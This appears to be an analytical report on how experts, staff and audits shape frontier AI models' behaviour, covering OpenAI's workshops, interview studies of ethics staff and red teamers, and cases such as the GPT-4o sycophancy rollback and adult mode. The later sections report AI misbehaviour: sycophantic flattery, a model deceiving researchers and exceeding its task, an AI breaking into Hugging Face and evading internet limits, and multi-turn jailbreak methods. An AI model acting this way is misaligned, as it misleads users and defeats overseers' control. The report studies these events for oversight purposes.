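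When a long-running audit changes its grader, the effect on scores can look like a change in the models. SpeechMap later replaced its grader, GPT-4o, with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, largely to save money, which meant that an xAI model was grading xAI's own products. An audit can also influence the models it measures. After SpeechMap reported that Grok 4 Fast had become more restrictive, the reasoning version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%, an increase SpeechMap attributes to its report.

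Models also change when no company has announced a new rule. In early September 2025, Dai and colleagues saw GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rise from none to 20%, or two pages. GPT-4.1's rose to 30% soon afterwards. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication at the time, but the researchers could only speculate about a connection. To check whether the increase was random, they sent GPT-4.1 the page "Abortion" another 100 times, and it openly refused 88 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests, and it never refused a page on skilled workers. Without 100 runs from August for comparison, it is hard to say how much the model had changed.

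An auditor cannot learn a model's rules by asking it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. Its *An Export We Don't Want* explains that some refusals cited a policy against criticizing any world leader, but the same models readily criticized the leaders of freer countries.

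The best natural experiment involves Grok, because xAI's changes to its system prompt are on record. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. If the reporters used the same underlying model each time, only the instructions differed.

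FlowingData (2025) reported that by the July 11 version of Grok, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reported that a business version without xAI's instructions gave much more neutral answers. The instructions clearly changed the model, though not always in the direction xAI seems to have wanted. Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect," and xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew that instruction.

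In May 2025, one xAI employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without approval. Grok repeated the claim in public until xAI disabled the line.

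## Observation and interviews inside companies

An audit can show how a model behaves, but not how people at the company decided what it should do. To learn that, researchers have to observe the work or interview the people who did it. Companies seldom give them access, so most of this research covers technology companies in general, and very little covers frontier developers. The research shows more clearly how staff and experts form their advice, and what obstructs it, than whether any model changed as a result.

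### Nine experts drafting rules for OpenAI

The most detailed published account of experts writing rules for a frontier developer comes from OpenAI's mental health workshops in early 2024, which Feng and colleagues attended over 15 weeks. Eight of the nine experts had doctorates in clinical psychology, and the ninth had a master's degree. They met online once or twice a week for 60 to 90 minutes, so the 19 workshops took 19 to 29 hours, though not everyone came each time. OpenAI or one of its collaborators set each agenda, and OpenAI and its data suppliers recruited and paid the experts.

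Discussions were richer when the experts had example conversations in front of them. In one conversation, where the user had dark thoughts, an expert wanted the model to ask how serious the thoughts were, how long the user had had them and who could offer support. Another suggested asking how safe the user felt on a scale from 0 to 10. A third wanted the model to find out what the user could afford before recommending a therapist. A mistake that kept appearing in the model's replies was an obvious candidate for a rule. The experts also spent a lot of time wording labels, though the facilitators thought a language model could have polished the wording later.

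For most of the workshops, the experts had no model that followed their rules. Therapists may deliberately play down a client's feelings, which can help, but the group thought a model would struggle to do this well and wrote a rule against it. They couldn't check whether the rule worked or had side effects, such as making a model treat every disappointment as a disaster. One expert worried that a rule that sounded good might have unexpected consequences. The experts could have tried their rules on a public chatbot, but the researchers saw no one do so, possibly because the experts were busy or didn't know how to give a chatbot standing instructions. The researchers showed them early versions of a drafting tool only in the last three workshops. In the first of those, the experts could write a rule and see how a model's reply changed.

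Feng and colleagues watched the experts advise and vote on draft rules, which is stronger evidence than a company's statement that it consulted someone. But the researchers don't trace any rule into a training dataset, a grader or a released version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's big update on users in distress came about a year and a half later, and the company credits a much larger group of clinicians with helping. Some of the workshop rules may have shaped that update, but nobody seems to have published evidence of this.

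### A comparison of two drafting tools

Feng and colleagues developed their drafting tool into PolicyPad, an online editor where a small group drafts rules together and immediately sees how a model following them would answer. After changing a rule, an expert can regenerate the model's reply to an example conversation, or continue the conversation to see whether the rule still works. The group can also edit a reply together, and a second model then suggests a rule that would have produced the edited version. Five of OpenAI's experts later helped test PolicyPad, and staff of an OpenAI grant program supported the project.

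The test involved 22 experts in eight groups of two to four. Ten worked in mental health and had an average of 10.5 years of practical experience, and twelve worked in law and had an average of 5.6. Each group had 25 minutes to draft rules on conversational tone and 25 minutes to draft firm limits on what the model may do, using PolicyPad for one task and a simpler tool for the other. The researchers varied which tool came first and which task each was used for. Because every group used both tools, an unusually inventive group would have raised the results for both.

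The simpler tool had the same shared editor and model in a sidebar, but no built-in example conversations, suggested rules or automatic check against drafting guidelines. Experts who wanted examples could ask for a separate document listing users' opening messages.

The researchers judged whether each rule was new by comparing it with the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and the results of earlier workshops with legal experts. GPT-4.1 assessed each rule three times, under different definitions of novelty, and only rules that passed all three times went forward. Two of the researchers then judged those rules independently. Their initial agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.41), and they settled most differences by discussion. They counted the two rules they still disagreed on as not new.

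| | PolicyPad | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | 40 | 10 |
| New rules as a share of all rules | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| All rules (calculated from the rows above) | 77 | 55 |
| Covers important considerations (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Other experts' agreement with the rules (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |

The groups wrote about 40% more rules with PolicyPad, and a much larger share of those rules were new. One legal group wanted the model to answer users' questions about what they can do, but refer them to a lawyer for questions about what they should do. Another wanted it to find out which jurisdiction applied before giving a full answer. One mental health group asked for crisis information with very little text around it. Another wanted the model to explain the limits of confidentiality early, as therapists do.

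Experts used both tools, so the result doesn't show that clinicians and lawyers write better rules than a company's own policy writers. It also doesn't show that the new rules were better than the old ones. Experts from other groups in the same field rated the two sets about equally, and the ratings were so high that there was little room for a difference to appear. The software may also explain part of the result, because the experts accepted every rule that the second model suggested. The researchers could compare the rules only with published documents. OpenAI and Anthropic keep more detailed guidance private, so either company may already have had some of the "new" rules.

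With PolicyPad, the experts could see the model's replies change as they edited the rules, feedback that OpenAI's workshops had mostly lacked. One legal expert said that everything the group had discussed was showing up in the replies. But this was an impression, and the researchers didn't measure how consistently the model followed the rules. They put the rules in the system prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. Feng and colleagues chose it partly because it had no detailed policy trained into it beyond basic safeguards. A commercial model that has already learned hundreds of rules might respond quite differently to a new one, especially if it conflicts with an old one.

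The experts also disagreed about how the model should behave. Some mental health experts thought it might reasonably act as a therapist for someone on a long waiting list, while others objected. Legal experts split over whether it should recommend a course of action, and some pointed out that lawyers' professional duties don't bind software. Mental health experts considered empathy essential, but legal experts found it out of place. Within a group, people rarely challenged each other directly, perhaps out of politeness. A company that consults one small group may therefore overestimate how much its members agree, and a company that consults several professions still has to choose between their conflicting views.

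### Persuasion in place of authority

Two interview studies describe how people whose job is to make AI products more ethical try to get rules that experts or staff have agreed on into those products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without that focus. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people in the US about their work at eight companies. Five of the companies sold mainly to businesses and three ran social media platforms.

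Many of the interviewees were engineers, and Ahlawat and colleagues chose not to recruit from legal or policy teams. The findings therefore concern people who want to change a product they don't control, whatever their training. Policy writers and clinicians are often in the same position.

Both studies found that these people usually have to persuade others because they can't require changes. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would let the team get in the way of a product launch. An applied scientist interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues was helping to reduce the risks of an important product three months before its release, and was told to do their best because "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but they evidently didn't settle who made the decision.

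Ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring a problem causes the product team little disruption, while a fix may delay a launch or remove a feature. One interviewee's team got a fairness metric into the company's standard testing platform, then found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Some interviewees thought this division of labor was right, because they believed product managers should weigh ethics against cost and benefits to users, and saw their own job as supplying good information.

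Successful persuasion often began with personal relationships. One member of a trust and safety team would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended the presentation of results. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Ahlawat and colleagues identified three arguments that worked, each of which had a weakness:

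| Argument | Why it works | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires it | Companies fear lawsuits, penalties and damage to their reputation | Harms that no current or likely law covers |
| It makes the product better | It matches the product team's own goals | Harms to small groups, or fixes that reduce use of the product |
| There is a crisis | Managers want a quick solution and ask fewer questions | Problems that haven't yet caused a scandal |

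The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any executive's objections. Crises gave staff only temporary power, but the results could last. For example, one engineer developed a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content during periods of unrest or elections, and this grew into a broader project.

If none of the three arguments applied, little happened. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to make a change that seriously harmed the product when there was no near-term legal risk. Another interviewee had worked on making AI systems easier to understand until the team switched to legal compliance. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance from a product team that thought there was too little of it to affect the team's main goals. Under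 the same pattern, a rule about suicide would have a much better chance than a rule about how a model responds to people who write in a minority dialect.

Some companies gave ethics staff formal power. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described mandatory assessments at the start of development, after which a committee had to approve any sensitive use. At some companies in the other study, ethics review was a normal part of a release, like privacy and security reviews. Reviewers could require essential changes before launch and schedule the rest for later. Interviewees generally liked these arrangements, which made outcomes depend less on personal relationships.

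Even so, the product team usually made the final decision. In one case, an ethics team most wanted to block certain sensitive requests and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team saw the ability to handle those requests as a selling point and kept it. As a compromise, it changed other parts of the system to follow the more cautious recommendations.

Persuasion also puts the people who do it at risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected that he would have to raise the alarm about a bad launch without any protection. Ali and colleagues found that such risks weighed most on people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many product teams may also never hear the arguments. When the researchers informally asked product managers at large technology companies, only one of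 the six who answered had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six people are far too few to generalize from, but a director the researchers interviewed had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company's algorithms for racial bias.

### Launch deadlines and late involvement

Ethics staff had their best experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build. More often, teams came to them after training the model, shortly before launch. A serious objection at that point means delay, and product teams resent it more than they would have six months earlier.

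Late involvement also limits which fixes are possible. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees had stopped spending much time on recommendations such as collecting new data, because the product team would ask for help only when it was too late to carry them out. Another estimated that product teams choose a superficial fix nine times out of ten when they act without responsible AI specialists. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its new products, and the list broke other systems.

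Anthropic's edits to Fable 5's system prompt shortly before release partly fit this pattern, although they were more careful than a list of blocked words. Experts who join at the testing stage will tend to influence the prompt more than the model.

Staff sometimes didn't know how much time they had, and one product manager said that product teams occasionally kept their release dates secret. Another interviewee's team couldn't get access to a version of the product that matched what users would see, and had to write its own software to collect the product's answers. Interviewees at more than one company said that people inside the company already knew about some of the problems that made news after the release of a generative AI system.

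Deadlines affect red teaming as well. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees came from technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before its public release.

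Some managers then hoped the testers would fail. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, because this would save trouble later. Another team got a weather prediction system to produce false reports of disasters, which managers at first considered using for publicity. When the testers found that they could also pause the system's weather sensors, the managers became angry and ordered them to stop. The defenders could not fix the weakness, which lay in the system's basic design.

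Ren and colleagues call this resistance. They also found two less dramatic problems. One was inertia, where testers miss faults because they think too much like the people who built the system. For example, testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the weaknesses that training suggests. The other was doing only what regulators would notice. Some testers worked from lists of banned words, and one engineer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst offender.

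In one of their cases, a company building an AI therapy product asked psychologists to guide its training, and they made suggestions during design and testing. The standard psychological questionnaires were sound, but users found them confusing or annoying when they came from a chatbot, and long ones made some users anxious, so the company shortened them. Although the psychologists knew their patients, they didn't know how people behave with a chatbot, which is a good reason to show experts real conversations before asking them for rules. OpenAI's experts had example conversations, but no record of how users responded to the changes they proposed.

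Testers had some successes too. One used ChatGPT to rewrite scarce examples of convincing misinformation into many versions, and the small red team began to lead exercises that the defenders had dominated. At the therapy company, staff brought in a human counselor when a user helping to test the system showed signs of serious distress. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early in development, when changes are still easy to make, and combining it with user research. Both recommendations are reasonable given the interviews, but the study didn't test them.

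### Metrics and reorganizations

Technology companies reward staff for improving a few central numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. They can reject good advice because nobody can express it in those terms. One intern worked at a company whose income depended on how much people used its platform. He had to find proof that slowing the platform down would cost less money than the harm it prevented, and he didn't think he saw proof that strong while he worked there. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness often wanted to know what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but there was usually no legal or scientific answer.

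Ethics staff adapted by producing their own measures. One team saved engineers from examining results for hundreds of user groups by summarizing how much the results varied and which groups stood out. A social media company that lacked data on users' ethnicity and gender instead measured the gap between individual users' experiences. Several teams built such measures into the systems engineers already used to test changes. This made problems harder to overlook, though product teams could still decide not to fix them.

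Rubrics let experts at frontier developers influence the model more directly, since nobody has to persuade a product manager each time it gives a bad answer. But rubrics favor advice that is easy to score. It is much easier to check whether a reply mentions a crisis line than whether it would make a frightened person feel understood.

Because of frequent reorganizations, the same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. For people who depend on persuasion, a reorganization can also undo months of work on relationships with a product team. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees were laid off shortly before or after they took part. One company dismissed a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer.

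Written procedures and automated tests can outlast the people who created them, and many interviewees tried to build tools that other teams could reuse. They would try a measure on one product, show that it was useful, and then add it to the company's shared systems. But a test may stay in use after everyone has forgotten what its author was worried about.

### Definitions of harm that testers inherit

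Experts can also influence a model through the collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test it. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people the team invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study gives little information about authority inside companies.

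None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though some saw the need. One said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate, and suggested working with scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

Without such experts, the testers made the decisions themselves or adopted someone else's. Those who reused an existing collection of requests generally accepted its categories of harm. One tester concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 requests about copyright from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how its creators had labeled them. A team studying stigma kept only the examples that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A researcher working abroad didn't know whether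 to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between the two countries.

Some testers based these definitions on guidelines from OpenAI or Anthropic, and one used an OpenAI tool that detects harmful content to choose which requests to include. If a policy writer at OpenAI helped define that tool's categories, those categories would shape tests that university researchers run on other companies' models. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that testers rarely questioned such definitions after adopting them, so poor definitions could spread too.

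Nineteen of the 22 researchers in the study had tested only single messages. This is a serious gap for mental health, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have found that long conversations can be harder for their models. One tester explained that a model may refuse a dangerous request when someone makes it openly but give detailed instructions when the person approaches the subject over several messages. The companies' policy experts now design conversations like this, so their methods seem to be ahead of most of the researchers' methods on this point.

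### Whether the findings apply to frontier developers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, concludes that work on generative AI remains "substantially under-studied." It calls for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and stakes of development may create different problems from those at older technology companies. It also recommends studying people who turn regulations into company policy. Access remains difficult. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. This could bias the results in either direction, since frustrated employees may be more eager to talk but also have more to fear.

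The findings on authority probably apply least well to frontier developers. A fairness specialist at a social media company asks another team to change a product built for some other purpose. At a frontier developer, the model's behavior is the product. OpenAI's policy writers work within its research organization and help set safety priorities for launches, so they have less need to convince people that the subject is important. But they probably still have to persuade the researchers who choose the training data and reward weights, because writing a rule doesn't by itself give them control over either.

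Deadlines probably matter at least as much. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant less than six weeks after its October 2025 update on users in distress, and the new model lost some of that update's improvement on the company's fixed tests. Releases this close together may give staff who want to protect an earlier gain only weeks to notice a decline, find the cause and argue for a fix, though the timing doesn't prove that the schedule caused this decline.

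Frontier developers also reorganize, but the effect could be different there. OpenAI's team mergers moved policy writers closer to the people who train models, which may give the writers the early involvement that ethics staff elsewhere wanted.

Ahlawat and colleagues conducted their interviews between February and July 2023, during widespread layoffs and before the recent lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. They found that companies respond to legal risk more than to any other argument, which suggests that frontier developers would invest most in the subjects of those lawsuits. OpenAI's job notices did shift towards mental health and teenagers, although the company may have had other reasons. If these staff get their influence from the law, clinicians who advise on suicide have far more influence today than they would have had in 2022, even with the same expertise and much the same advice.

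## Cases where staff advice met a company decision

Between April 2025 and October 2026, several disagreements between AI companies and the people who advised them became public. These cases show more concretely than interviews do who could only advise, who could delay a release and who could stop one. Most were at OpenAI, and many of the details come from newspapers rather than the company.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

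In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates that changed its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. The April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data.

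Before its launch, the combined model also scored generally well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the staff who tested it by hand, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks," said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about a change in its tone and style. They didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

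OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly. Some may have been engineers, and nothing indicates that any were clinicians or trust and safety staff. The case is therefore only partly about non-engineering staff, although judging a model's tone is non-engineering work no matter who does it. A psychiatrist might have named the problem more easily, but only if a conversation that revealed it had come up in a session.

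OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against testers' vague unease about the update. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI decided that users' positive reaction mattered more than the testers' doubts and launched the update.

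That reaction was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial measured success partly by the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in that trial. The hands-on sessions were one of the few checks without this bias.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of extreme flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a deliberately absurd business idea and said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500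 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite the testers' advice, but later called it "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had noticed something its measurements had missed. The company's reversal suggests that the advice was worth following.

### How a reward for approval can change the winner

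An example with invented scores shows how the new reward could have had this effect. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight *w* and approval has the rest, the totals are:

candid answer = 0.8*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.4*w*

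flattering answer = 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.3*w*

The two are equal when *w* = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Training favors the candid answer above that weight and the flattering answer below it.

This also helps explain how several changes that look harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose the main signal starts with a weight of 0.80, and each of three changes reduces that weight by 0.04.

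| Changes made | Weight of main signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.660 |
| Any one | 0.76 | 0.704 | 0.672 |
| Any two | 0.72 | 0.688 | 0.684 |
| All three | 0.68 | 0.672 | 0.696 |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see the candid answer score higher every time. The real changes were surely less simple. New data doesn't reduce a weight directly, and OpenAI found that memory made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was true in general. But OpenAI, too, attributes the flattery to the combined effect of the changes.

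None of these scores included the testers' doubts. A tester who tries the finished model can only ask someone to hold it back or retrain it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if user trials looked good. It also promised better tests and more open announcements.

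By the end of July, outsiders still couldn't tell whether any of this had happened. Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes, with no technical details and no way for anyone else to verify them. The public also didn't know who had approved the April update or what scores a model needed for release. There is more evidence now:

| Promise | Later evidence |
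|---|---|
| Test more kinds of behavior before release | OpenAI published scores for emotional reliance on GPT-5.1 Instant in November 2025 |
| Check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI published a test covering 225 of its clauses in March 2026 |
| Disclose known limitations, even for small updates | OpenAI reported that its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm |
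| Block launches because of behavior | Mixed |

OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 Instant and the August 2026 update despite worse results on some fixed tests, while tests with real users showed no reliable decline. OpenAI had said it might still block a launch in this situation, which resembles that of April 2025, when it gave reassuring user data more weight than another warning.

However, neither release clearly broke the promise. OpenAI had committed to formally considering behavior, and a model can get somewhat worse and still be good enough. Without knowing the passing scores, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI carefully decided to accept a small decline or decided to ignore it.

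The best evidence that a model's behavior can now stop its launch is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and telling users what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also tried to deceive researchers in internal tests (summarized in Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the cancellation to CTV News (Ha, *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

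Deception and unreliability were among the problems OpenAI had promised to treat as launch-blocking, so canceling the release appears to keep that promise. But the company might have canceled it even without the lessons of 2025. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can do more immediate damage than a chatbot that flatters people, and OpenAI was under pressure at the time. It had disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in unintended ways, and it had paused development of its most capable models to examine their safeguards. The published accounts credit internal testing in general, so they give no basis for crediting policy writers or outside experts.

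### The dispute over adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He hadn't warned his employees, and the company had introduced its council on well-being only hours earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman argued that OpenAI wasn't the world's "moral police" and suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

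When OpenAI briefed the council on its plans in January 2026, all eight members reportedly objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use it. One member mentioned people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach."

OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. It isn't clear whether the members held a formal vote, which would not have bound the company. The Decoder mentions one, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes only a unanimous warning.

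The error rate of OpenAI's age-prediction system supported the concern about minors. At one point, the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would have given about 12 million of them access to erotica, though many would never have asked for it. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system could be perfect. Requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult could reduce these errors, but it would also misclassify more adults as minors.

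Employees raised further concerns, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the loss of real relationships. OpenAI also had trouble allowing erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or sex without consent. The planned version would produce only text, not images, audio or video.

OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it several times. In early March it delayed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. It said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed, and that adult mode was still coming. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* ["ChatGPT considers allowing adult content"], 2026).

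So far, the council's members have got most of what they wanted, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed. "Internal concerns" could include their objections, those of employees, or both. A 12% error rate might have been enough to delay the launch even if the council had approved the launch. The delay also left ChatGPT's existing behavior in place. Preserving behavior can be an important effect of advice, but comparing old and new models will not detect it.

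The age problem also affects other protections. In August 2026, OpenAI began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). A teenager the system mistakes for an adult won't automatically get these protections, however well experts designed them.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's head of product policy, had also opposed adult mode. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her, according to CNN (2026). OpenAI said that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she called "absolutely false," and that the dismissal was unrelated to anything she had raised at work. No public evidence settles the disagreement, and the order of events doesn't establish a motive. Her opposition did not end work on adult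 mode, which OpenAI still said in March that it intended to launch.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Meta's chatbot standards show that policy staff do not always argue for more protection. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what chatbot behavior employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

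Rules of this kind can affect training indirectly. If an annotator's instructions classify a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, the annotator has no reason to mark it down, and the model doesn't learn to avoid it. But the document was evidence of Meta's standards, not of how often its chatbots behaved this way.

OpenAI's council objected for good reasons but could not enforce its objection. Meta's policy and legal staff had the authority to approve the standards and used it badly. Giving such staff more power would therefore help only if they made good decisions, which might require someone with different expertise to check their work. A child psychologist, for example, would almost certainly have objected to those passages. Reuters, which had no formal power over Meta, got the passages removed by asking about them.

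### Two departures from OpenAI

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left at the end of July 2026 after less than a year. She had worked on ethical methods for developing models, relations between people and AI, and whether machines could be conscious. She was the company's only full-time ethicist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* ("OpenAI ethics head Chloé Bakalar quietly leaves after less than a year," 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

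OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that no single person or team was responsible for ethics, because several research teams considered it as they built models. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't named a replacement by August. Bakalar gave no public reason for leaving, so her departure isn't evidence of a dispute.

OpenAI's arrangement may lead teams to consider ethics early, but several teams are harder to hold responsible than one person. Nobody has published evidence that Bakalar's work at OpenAI or her departure changed how any model behaves.

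David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, and gave his reasons in detail. He had worked there for three and a half years and led transparency work on the safety team. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "An OpenAI veteran's resignation letter reveals the truth Altman least wants to admit."

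He mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, then looking for problems and fixing them, which the company calls "iterative deployment." He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

One of his examples was an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards afterwards, but a model in training then got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down, but it only alerted staff.

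Robinson also quoted Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and had written of a real risk that people could soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly. If that is true, Robinson argued, companies can no longer learn by trial and error, because they may not get a second try. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He also thought they needed a new science of alignment before they built much stronger models.

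He thought new laws or company rules wouldn't be enough because the problem was OpenAI's culture. He described his former colleagues as smart and well-intentioned, but wrote that OpenAI was not careful enough "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address some of the failures that Robinson described, but not his claim that the pace of releases leaves too little time for care. On that point, OpenAI could point out that it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra days before.

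The disagreement depends largely on whether a failure can be undone. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI restored the old model within days, and it argued in May 2025 that real use reveals subtle problems that tests miss. That is a reasonable defense for changes in tone, although restoring the old model does little for anyone who stopped taking medication that weekend. The defense is much weaker for a model that can break into another company's computers.

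Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of safety in aviation or nuclear power, or of managing risk in the financial system. This is one person's recollection, and OpenAI may employ such people elsewhere, but it suggests a gap in the expertise that AI companies seek. OpenAI has consulted hundreds of clinicians about what its models should say and hires biosecurity specialists to write policy, but specialists from the fields Robinson named would add knowledge of how an organization can avoid accidents.

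Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. Many commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that people leave AI companies and criticize them only after making a fortune, and others elsewhere wanted such writers to disclose how much stock they held. Defenders replied that an insider knows the culture, and that having enough money to speak out doesn't make someone wrong. Robinson's finances might affect how much weight to give his impressions, but they don't cast doubt on the incidents he described, which OpenAI had itself disclosed.

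### Who could advise, delay or veto

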